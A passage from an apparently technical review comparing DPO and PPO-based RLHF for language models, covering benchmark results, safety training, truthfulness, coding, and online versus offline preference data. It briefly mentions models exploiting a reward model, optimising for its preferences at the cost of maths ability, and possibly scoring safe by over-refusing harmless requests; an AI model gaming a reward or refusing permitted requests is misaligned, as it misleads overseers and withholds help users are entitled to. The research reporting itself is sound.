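Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. For each dataset, they ran DPO directly on the pairs. They also trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to run PPO on prompts from that dataset.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
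| StackExchange | Votes on answers in online forums | 60,908 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers who compare two chatbots' answers | 20,465 |
| HH-RLHF | Human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness | 60,908 |
| Nectar | Rankings by a language model | 60,908 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's scores for separate qualities, such as helpfulness | 60,908 |

Both methods used the same preference labels, but PPO took far more computing time. On UltraFeedback, DPO took about nine hours and PPO about three days. Generating new answers took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

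The 11 benchmarks fall into six categories. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, tests factuality. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, measured as the share of answers that are both true and informative. Two benchmarks cover reasoning, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and two cover coding. For safety, ToxiGen uses prompts designed to provoke hateful text, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses malicious requests but still answers harmless ones that look similar. The remaining three cover instruction following. In two versions of AlpacaEval, a judge model compares answers, and in IFEval, a program checks whether an answer obeys constraints such as a minimum length.

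This table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points:

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
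| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Average | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

### Whether PPO is safer

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, averaged over five datasets, and they name safety as one of the areas where PPO improves most. The whole gain comes from Chatbot Arena, where PPO was 12.1 points ahead. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind on average.

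Training on Chatbot Arena preferences made the model less safe with both methods. Its safety score fell from 91.8 to 79.4 after PPO and to 67.3 after DPO, so the drop was about half as large with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who vote on the site generally prefer more toxic answers, which would mean that both methods were trained on labels that favored toxicity.

PPO may have done less damage because its KL penalty applies to the answers the model actually writes, as the coverage arguments would predict. Or it may have learned less from the votes. DPO beat PPO on reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following with this dataset, which would make sense if the DPO model had picked up more of what the voters liked, good and bad. The second explanation would matter to a developer whose labelers value harmlessness, because a method that learns less from bad safety labels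 might also learn less from good ones. The closest test is HH-RLHF, whose labels cover harmlessness. DPO raised the safety score there by 1.6 points and PPO by 1.0, a difference too small to settle the question.

The safety tests also left little room for improvement. Supervised fine-tuning had already raised Llama 2's score from 32.7 to 91.8, so the experiment could detect a drop in safety much more easily than a gain. The PPO model trained with the UltraFeedback reward model also scored 91.8, even though that reward model picked the better answer only 52.2% of the time on a separate set of safety comparisons, which is close to chance.

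In this experiment, PPO lost less safety than DPO on one dataset whose voters seem to have favoured toxic answers, which is not enough to conclude that PPO is safer in general. Xu and colleagues trained on labels for safety itself and found that both methods reduced harmful answers and that PPO's answers were more helpful.

### Truthfulness, coding and instructions

On truthfulness, DPO led PPO by 2.5 points on average and was ahead on four of the five datasets. It led by 8.0 points on Nectar, and without that dataset its average lead falls to 1.1. The exception was UltraFeedback, where PPO led by 2.2 points and both methods got their best overall scores.

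The dataset mattered more for truthfulness than the algorithm did. Training on UltraFeedback raised the score from 56.6 to 69.3 with DPO and to 71.5 with PPO, while training on StackExchange lowered it slightly with both methods.

DPO's gain of almost 13 points on TruthfulQA is hard to reconcile with the view that it changes only tone. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation for the gain. Ivison and colleagues say that they used a version of UltraFeedback without TruthfulQA's prompts. Their appendix also reports a DPO model trained only on the UltraFeedback subset made up of those prompts, and it scored 55.7, slightly below the starting model.

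Factuality scores hardly changed under either method, staying between 54.9 and 56.0 compared with 55.4 before training. This suggests that preference training does little to teach new facts.

PPO's most consistent advantage was in coding, where it beat DPO on all five datasets. The starting model scored 45.1. On average, PPO raised the score to 46.4 and DPO lowered it to 43.5, so more than half of the gap came from DPO making the model worse. On Nectar, DPO's coding score fell to 39.0.

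The reasoning gain is less consistent, since most of it again comes from Nectar. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their working on maths problems, even without examples to copy, and they suggest that this may explain the improvement. Writing out steps changes how a model presents an answer, but it can also change whether the answer is right, so format and substance are harder to separate for reasoning than for customer-service replies.

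PPO and DPO models differed by only 0.1 points on average in instruction following, but by more on individual tests. PPO models did better on both versions of AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers, with an average lead of 3.4 points on the second version. Since the category averages three tests, PPO must have trailed by at least about three points on the third, IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers obey constraints.

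### What a lead of 0.7 points is worth

PPO had a higher overall score than DPO on all five datasets. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so PPO probably has some advantage. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the published comparison has no error bars. An appendix also gives an overall score of 61.7 for the same PPO setup that scores 62.2 in the main comparison, a difference equal to most of PPO's average lead.

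PPO's lead also depends heavily on the safety result from Chatbot Arena. Without the safety category, the lead averages about 0.35 points.

Changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the overall scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Switching from DPO to PPO on HH-RLHF raised the score by 0.1 points, while keeping DPO and training on UltraFeedback instead raised it by 3.2.

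PPO can use a larger reward model and unlabelled prompts, which standard DPO can't, and a comparison on equal labels leaves out both. When the team replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%, but the overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8. By running PPO on GSM8K's own training questions with a large reward model, the team raised accuracy from the starting model's 46% to 62%. Adding maths and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve overall performance, so extra prompts seem to help mainly when a developer has a specific target.

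### Dialogue and competitive programming

Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO baseline for the HH-RLHF conversations in 2023. Xu and colleagues built one in 2024 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers won 42% of the time and DPO's won 30%, with 28% ties. A reward model not used in training gave PPO an average score of 0.718, DPO 0.611 and the SFT model 0.532.

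The gap was smaller when each model's answers were compared with the preferred answers in the dataset. PPO won 57% of these comparisons and lost 22%, while DPO won 55% and lost 24%. The two methods also scored nearly the same on the benchmarks of Ivison and colleagues after training on HH-RLHF, at 57.9 and 57.8. The two studies used different models and amounts of data, but together they suggest that PPO's advantage on this dataset lies more in which answers a judge prefers than in measured abilities. The dialogue scores don't separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so they can't show whether PPO improved both.

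Xu and colleagues tuned PPO by normalizing its estimates of how much better each answer was than expected, using larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training. On dialogue these changes barely mattered, and even untuned PPO, at 0.706, beat DPO. On programming they determined whether PPO improved on the SFT model. On one set of introductory problems, the SFT model solved 38.6%, untuned PPO solved 18.0%, and tuned PPO solved 44.4%. A team that tried only the untuned version would have concluded that PPO damages a model, which may be part of why so many groups struggled to reproduce RLHF. Because the KL penalty in tuned PPO is measured from a moving reference model, tuned PPO also optimizes a slightly different objective from the one used to derive DPO.

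The most dramatic result came from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. For each problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs. The team ran these on the public tests, then submitted ten to the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, the PPO model solved 22.4%, and the DPO model solved none. After one epoch, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code.

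PPO and DPO learned from different data in this comparison. PPO received a verifiable reward from running the model's own programs on test cases, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs stored in the dataset. Either the more reliable reward or the use of newly generated programs could have produced much of the gap. However, accurate labels alone were not enough to make DPO perform well. An iterative version that used test cases to label the model's own programs solved only 3.2% of the problems.

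A score of zero shows that DPO can break a model on a hard task when the preference pairs are unsuitable, but not that DPO usually ruins coding. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on ordinary preference data, their models lost at most 7.4 points on easier programming tests.

### Poems and slogans

If DPO is particularly good at format, it should do well on tasks with strict layout rules. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *3D-Properties* by having Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese and English model, write Chinese poems and slogans. A classical quatrain must have four lines of five or seven characters, and its second and fourth lines must rhyme. A program scored the poems against rules like these, with 1 as a perfect score.

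| Measure | Before training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem: number of lines | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Poem: characters per line | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Poem: rhyme | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Poem: tone pattern | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Poem: title | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Slogan: word count | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Slogan: content | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

"Tone pattern" refers to the pitch of Chinese syllables, which has nothing to do with tone of voice.

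DPO improved every measure, so it can teach format. But PPO did better on six of the seven, including most of the explicit rules. On those six, DPO achieved between 55% and 85% of PPO's improvement. DPO was ahead only on the number of lines, by 0.02. PPO also led on the content of slogans, which is closer to substance. These results do not fit the view that DPO is suited to format and RLHF to everything else.

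On their own, these results are weak evidence. Yan and colleagues describe the comparison in a single paragraph and do not specify that the two methods used the same preference pairs, and the smallest gaps could be due to chance. The result also seems inconsistent with PPO's apparent losses on IFEval, where the constraints were similarly explicit. PPO may follow format rules better when its training concentrates on a few of them, as it presumably did for poems, than when it learns from general chat preferences.

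### Rankings across model sizes

The models in these 2024 experiments are now old. Shi and colleagues (2026) used a learned reward model, but with GPT-2-large, which is much smaller than Tülu 2. Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) covers more methods and model sizes in about 240 training runs, but trains on maths problems with a verifiable reward. Li also cites a study by Spangher and colleagues (2025) with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, but notes that it used a single model size.

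Li trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the 7,473 training problems, while SFT used the dataset's correct solutions. Li used variants of GRPO with no KL penalty for reinforcement learning but did not run PPO, so the results do not show whether DPO matches RLHF.

The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each model answered correctly in the required format. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length.

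| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Best GRPO variant | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run |

The rankings of the methods change with model size. Reinforcement learning was slightly behind DPO at 0.5 billion parameters and 8.9 points ahead at 1.5 billion. Among the three methods in the table that don't use reinforcement learning, SimPO was the worst at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion. A developer who chooses a method by testing it on a small model could therefore make a poor choice for a larger one.

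Much of this reversal comes from answer format. Li also scored the answers under a looser rule that extracts a number even when the layout is wrong. At 7 billion parameters, DPO ranks first under that rule with 85.0%, while SimPO drops to 81.0%, behind two other DPO variants and just ahead of SFT. The looser rule is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, since SimPO unexpectedly scores lower under it than under the strict one. But a ranking that depends on how the final number is extracted is a weak basis for choosing an algorithm.

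The scoring rule matters even more for the 3-billion-parameter model, where it determines whether training helped. Before training, that model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one. DPO raised the strict score but lowered the looser one to 42.9%. This sensitivity to scoring also weakens Li's conclusion that model size matters far more than the algorithm, by around 50 points. With the same training technique at both sizes, DPO's strict score was almost 68 points higher at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion. But the untrained models' scores already differed by 65 points, mostly because the smaller one had failed to lay out its answers correctly.

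Li then compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, running each five times. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Yan and colleagues found that two variants improved some maths results but did worse than plain DPO on poems.

The variants may still differ in quality, even though none was a significant winner. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Li puts the chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations at 80%, but with five runs per variant it is only about 20%, and lower still after the correction. A software fault also kept the order of the training data fixed between runs, and 12 of the 20 methods ended every run with the same loss. Yet Li reports a spread in accuracy for every method, which is hard to reconcile with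 identical training.

Outside GSM8K, the differences between algorithms were small. At 1.5 billion parameters, the trained models' average scores on three tests of general reasoning and common sense were within 0.47 points of one another, and the untrained model's score fell within that range. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, the five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another. That is less than the standard error of a single score, so the changes in ranking there are probably noise.

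Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly for the task in the training data. A simpler explanation is that brief training on school maths barely affected these other abilities, so the algorithms had little room to differ. The methods might have generalized differently if the training data had covered honesty or refusals, but none of the tests measured those outcomes. The experiment also has no reinforcement learning results at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so DPO's eight-point gain on the largest model can't be compared with reinforcement learning.

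## Experiments on where the training responses come from

When PPO beats offline DPO on the same preference data, the cause could be that it trains on answers the model generates during training, that it uses a separate reward model, or that it updates the model with reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried to separate these possible causes, mostly by applying the DPO loss to answers generated during training.

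### How iterative DPO works

One round of iterative DPO goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts, which need no human labels.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score the answers with a reward model, another judge or an automatic checker.
4. Pair the best answer with the worst. If a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, pair a random right answer with a random wrong one, and skip prompts where all the answers are right or all are wrong.
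5. Apply the DPO loss to the pairs, then start again with the updated model.

Developers can choose how often to update the model that writes the training responses. Older versions of DPO update it only after training on the whole dataset, fully online DPO updates it after every training step, and semi-online DPO updates it at an interval between the two.

The loop brings back two parts of RLHF, the reward model and the compute-heavy sampling of answers during training. It still leaves out PPO's reinforcement learning update and the estimates of expected reward that the update depends on. It also eases the coverage problem, since the pairs now contain answers that the model itself writes.

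### Online DPO against reinforcement learning

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* comes closest to isolating the effect of the reinforcement learning update. A team at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offline, semi-online and online DPO and with GRPO, using the same source of rewards for every method. For offline DPO, the starting model wrote the answers, so the preference pairs were on-policy at the first step. This is a more favourable test of offline DPO than training on another model's answers.

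The team first trained on maths problems with known answers, where a program could check each result. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three test sets:

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
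| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO gained 6.3 points, GRPO 10.7 and online DPO 11.3. The difference between GRPO and online DPO is well within the standard errors, so reinforcement learning had no visible advantage once DPO also used answers generated during training. DPO did about as well when the model generating those answers was updated only every 100 steps.

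The gap between offline and online DPO has a second possible cause here. The team updated the reference model in the semi-online and online runs but kept it fixed in the offline run, so the online models were freer to move away from the starting model. This seems to have mattered, because online DPO with a fixed reference model was more likely to collapse into very short answers and lose accuracy.

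Open-ended instructions have no checker, so the team used a reward model to score answers to 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The team kept the reference model fixed in all the DPO runs, which makes this the cleaner comparison. The next table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, each with two judge models.

| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
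|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh answers mattered more here than on maths. Offline DPO gained 7.4 points on AlpacaEval and online DPO gained 30.8, with GPT-4o as the judge. Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four comparisons and lost the fourth, so we again have little evidence that the reinforcement learning update was needed.

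These scores measure a judge model's preferences, and part of the gain may come from format. The reward model tended to score long answers higher, and the online models' answers grew longer during training. The team chose among saved versions of each model by a length-adjusted reward, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Neither benchmark scores safety or truthfulness separately.

Because every method used the same reward model, the experiment also can't show whether a separate reward model is useful. And we can't conclude that online DPO always performs as well as RLHF, since RLHF did better in some of Shi and colleagues' small experiments.

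### Why the timing of the answers matters

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested several explanations for the online advantage. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human preferences and used it to relabel four public datasets, treating its judgments as ground truth. The offline runs trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a smaller preference model learned from those pairs and then labelled new answers.

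Both kinds of run used IPO, a method related to DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. The main models had 770 million parameters. The team compared them at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, so that a model couldn't look better merely because it had moved further.

Online training generally outperformed offline training at equal KL divergence, and its best models beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The gap was large for summarization and helpfulness but smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Better tuning of the online runs can't explain the gap, since the team searched over settings for the offline runs and used a single setting for the online ones. Online training was still open to reward exploitation. Win rates eventually fell with both kinds of training as the model moved further from the SFT model.

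The advantage of online training does not seem to come only from a wider range of answers. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling them, and training an offline model on them. Using the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. In random order, the same pairs with the same labels brought little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena, where the offline model came close to the online one. Slight shuffling did no harm, which fits the later success of semi-online DPO. So a pair seems to be most useful at a point in training when the model might have written those answers itself.

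Better answers did not close the gap either. Offline training barely improved the SFT model when the finished online model, which had a very high win rate, wrote both answers in each pair. It worked better when at least one of the two came from the SFT model. Larger language models, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. In Meta's 2025 experiments, the gap persisted in a much newer 8-billion-parameter model.

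### When fresh answers are unnecessary

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the benefit of on-policy data depends on how often the reference model already writes good answers. They varied how stale PPO's samples were on artificial tasks where the reward depended only on an answer's length, so that they knew the true reward.

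Fresher samples brought faster progress when the reward favoured the shortest possible answer, which the reference model rarely wrote, but made little difference when the reward favoured the average length in the dataset. The team then made the first task harder by truncating 95% of the dataset's answers, so that the preference data no longer resembled the reference model's answers, and the advantage of fresh samples grew.

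On-policy DPO learned faster than PPO and reached a better result on the two tasks where good answers were rare. Tajwar and colleagues warn that this won't always happen. They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on more realistic chat preferences, using two algorithms other than DPO and PPO. Fresher answers again led to higher rewards.

If their finding extends to general alignment, it could explain why DPO has a reputation for changing only tone. The limit would come from the source of the answers rather than from the loss. An SFT model can already write politely, so offline DPO only has to make a common behaviour more common. Refusing a cleverly disguised harmful request may be much rarer, and offline DPO would then struggle with it. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments tested refusals in this way.

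Fresh sampling also has a limit, because the model must sometimes produce the right behaviour before the reward model can score it highly. If the model does so 1% of the time, a set of 25 samples will include at least one example for about 22% of prompts. If it does so one time in 10,000, that share falls to 0.25%. For behaviour this rare, a developer would do better to start with answers written by people or another model.

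### How a reward model can help without new information

The online advantage is surprising because the reward model learns from the same human labels as offline DPO, and its scores for new answers contain no new human judgments. According to the data processing inequality from information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why training a reward model first and then using it for online training can still work better.

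One study compared offline and online DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the language model, with one extra layer to produce a score, and was trained on the same preference pairs as offline DPO. In the online runs, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. The loss, settings and number of updates were the same as for offline DPO.

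Online DPO performed best, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO on the same labels, and it did better than a second pass of offline DPO. So the original labels contained useful information that offline DPO had not extracted.

Swamy and colleagues found evidence against several explanations for online DPO's lead over offline DPO. The lead can't come from an easier optimization algorithm, because both versions used the same one. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra training pairs make the search easier even when they add no information. The reward model also doesn't need a wide variety of training answers, since a round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO model when all the labelled summaries came from the SFT model.

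In that last experiment, resampling answers helped only after the model had changed. Online DPO that started from the SFT model only matched offline DPO, because the offline pairs had already been sampled from that model and labeled by GPT-4o itself.

They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the labels, and the second stage then only has to search among language models that do well under that rule, whereas offline DPO has to search among all the models that the network can represent. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' argument that a reward model can learn from fewer labels than DPO's implicit reward can.

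Two findings support it. The separate reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, even when both used the same underlying network. Reward models much smaller than the language model also picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models as large as the language model, as one would expect if judging is the simpler task.

Swamy and colleagues' results also suggest that a separate reward model has some value apart from the fresh answers. When they used DPO's implicit reward to pick the best of several summaries from the DPO model, the win rate rose, so DPO can do some of its own labelling. But a separate reward model ranked the summaries significantly better. They tested only the selection of summaries, without training the model further.

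Tang and colleagues had also found that preference models ranked answers more accurately than offline-trained language models did, but they doubted that this explained the online advantage. Among their offline models, those that ranked answers more accurately did not write better answers. The two results are compatible because a model that ranks answers well can improve another model by choosing its training pairs, even if training a language model to rank well does not necessarily teach it to write well.

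Swamy and colleagues' explanation may not extend to every part of general alignment, since they tested only summarization. Checking whether a summary is clear and complete is plausibly easier than writing it, but checking an unfamiliar factual claim may be as hard as making a correct one. If labelers cannot recognize well-written false claims, the reward model will not learn to recognize them from their labels.

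### Whether the preferred answers matter more

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer a competing account, in which the quality of the preferred answers largely determines how well DPO works. Suppose that the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. They show that the model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

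$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO therefore favours answers that are more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, and DPO reproduces the preferred answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect the trained model to be much better than those answers.

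The formula does not support this conclusion at the values of $\beta$ that developers normally use. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a good one and a bad one. The good one makes up 60% of the preferred answers and 50% of the rejected answers, and the reference model writes it half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies its odds by $1.5^{10}$, about 58, so the ideal DPO model writes it 98% of the time and is much better on average than the preferred answers. The limit applies more clearly to good answers that are missing from the data.

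To test the theory, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter SFT model on up to 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model had ranked five answers to each prompt.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| DPO, low preferred to worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| DPO, medium preferred to worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| DPO, high preferred to worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
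| DPO, best preferred to worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| DPO, best preferred to low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| DPO, best preferred to medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| DPO, best preferred to high | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| SFT on the best answers only | 35.8 | 57.1 |
| DPO, best preferred to the current model's answer | 37.6 | 58.0 |

The chat-quality results fit the theory well. Improving the preferred answers raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answers moved it by at most 2.9. SFT on the best answers alone produced almost all of the gain, so imitating good answers could explain most of the DPO model's improvement.

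Truthfulness, however, also depended on the rejected answers. Better preferred answers raised the TruthfulQA score by 6.1 points, while the choice of rejected answers changed it by up to 3.6. SFT alone raised the score by 10.3 points, and DPO on the best and worst answers raised it by 15.4. The contrast with bad answers therefore accounted for about a third of DPO's gain in truthfulness. Pan and colleagues' emphasis on preferred answers tends to obscure this.

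The last row of the table shows that when only the rejected answers were fresh, the result was close to SFT. When $\beta$ is small, every pair gets nearly the same weight, and training against the model's own random samples has no effect on average because the changes cancel out. Training then only makes the fixed preferred answers more likely, as SFT does. In the full iterative loop, by contrast, the reward model's scores determine which of the model's own answers become less likely, and the preferred answers improve as the model does.

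Iterative DPO may therefore work partly because it keeps supplying better preferred answers. But quality can't be the whole explanation, since Tang and colleagues' offline runs barely improved when trained on pairs from a much stronger model. Both answers in each pair came from that model, so the contrast was weak and neither answer resembled what the SFT model wrote. Pan and colleagues' best answers were usually paired with clearly worse ones. The two teams also used different losses and model sizes, and neither varied the freshness of the preferred answers separately from their quality. Pan and colleagues did not run RLHF, so their results do not show whether RLHF depends less than DPO on the quality of the preferred answers.

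One experiment added a small share of fresh, on-policy rejected answers to a fixed dataset. With high-quality preferred answers, a 10% share raised AlpacaEval from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8% to 82.2%, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. With low-quality preferred answers, AlpacaEval rose by only 1.9 points and TruthfulQA hardly changed. The drop in TruthfulQA is small, but it is a reason not to assume that on-policy data improve truthfulness just because they improve chat scores.

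### Forgetting

Fresh answers might also help a model keep abilities it already has. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. That does not mean online DPO has the same advantage over offline DPO, and the Meta team's results show that fresh answers alone do not prevent forgetting.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0% after online DPO on open-ended prompts alone. A model that had first reached 58.7% through online DPO on maths dropped to 33.3% after the same kind of open-ended training. The team attributes this drop to the model optimizing for the reward model's preferences. The team did not report maths scores for offline DPO on those prompts, so it is unclear whether offline training would have caused a larger or smaller drop.

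The order of training strongly affected the scores. Training on open-ended prompts first and maths second gave 54.7% on Math500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4o). Training on both together gave 57.3% and 65.6, which preserved almost all of the gain in maths and was slightly better on AlpacaEval than open-ended training alone.

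## Experiments on safety

DPO can teach a model to refuse most harmful requests, which changes what the model does and not only how it sounds. But in the most direct comparison, PPO made a model both safe and helpful, while DPO achieved one by sacrificing the other. DPO can even make a model less safe when the two answers in a preference pair are too similar. Its other faults, such as refusing harmless requests, seem to come more from the training data than from the algorithm.

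### PPO and DPO on the same safety data

In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, PPO's safety advantage came from a single dataset whose voters seem to have favoured toxic answers. Xu and colleagues ran a better test of safety training in 2024 with SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons. Its labels show which of two answers is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. The team merged these labels into a single preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

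These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model that SafeRLHF's creators released.

| Method | Safe answers | Harm score (lower is better) | Helpfulness relative to Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.1% | 0.00 | −2.12 |
| DPO | 95.8% | −6.82 | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −11.07 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | −12.08 | +1.69 |

All three preference methods made the model much safer, but both versions of DPO left it slightly less helpful than SFT had, while PPO raised helpfulness by almost four points. With the first Llama model, 93.1% of answers were safe after DPO and 98.6% after PPO, and again only PPO improved helpfulness.

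This table does not compare like with like. The PPO model started from an SFT model that had imitated answers to Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The DPO model started from one that had also imitated SafeRLHF's safe answers, and it then trained on only some of the pairs. The team's other runs show how much these choices mattered:

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness relative to Beaver |
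|---|---|---|
| PPO from general SFT | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO from safe SFT | 99.6% | +4.47 |
| DPO from general SFT, all pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO from safe SFT, all pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO from safe SFT, no pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| DPO from safe SFT, only pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Before any filtering, PPO scored 44 points higher than DPO on safety when both started from the general SFT model, and 28 points higher when both started from the safe one. These gaps are far larger than they appear in the first table.

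Filtering the training pairs changed both the safety and the helpfulness of DPO models, and the way the team merged the labels suggests why. When both answers in a pair are unsafe, DPO learns to favour an unsafe answer over a worse one. Removing these pairs raised safety by nine points and helpfulness by four. The labels reward helpfulness only when both answers are safe. Removing those pairs too raised safety by another 15 points but lowered helpfulness by more than five. No DPO model was both safe and helpful. One was more helpful than the PPO model in the first table, but it gave unsafe answers 19% of the time.

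Xu and colleagues trained a model with four rounds of iterative DPO, sampling and relabelling its own answers in each round. The model became 99.9% safe, but its helpfulness score never rose above −2.96. PPO reached +4.47 from the same starting model, so the starting model does not explain the low score. Iterative DPO does not always reduce helpfulness, since online DPO performed about as well as GRPO on chat quality in the Meta team's 2025 experiments. Xu and colleagues sampled new answers only once per round, which may have contributed to the loss.

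Two learned models from SafeRLHF's creators produced all of these scores, one rating helpfulness and the other harm. Xu and colleagues did not use either model in training. But PPO optimizes against a learned reward model too, and if that model and the evaluators were trained on similar comparisons, they may share errors that inflate PPO's scores. The evaluation also did not separately count refusals of harmless requests, so a model could have earned a high safety rate partly by refusing too much.

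### How DPO can reduce refusals

DPO on all the SafeRLHF pairs at least improved safety. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which direct preference training made a model less safe. The training was meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but the model's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate fell because training moved probability from the preferred answers, which were refusals, to harmful ones, an effect called likelihood displacement.

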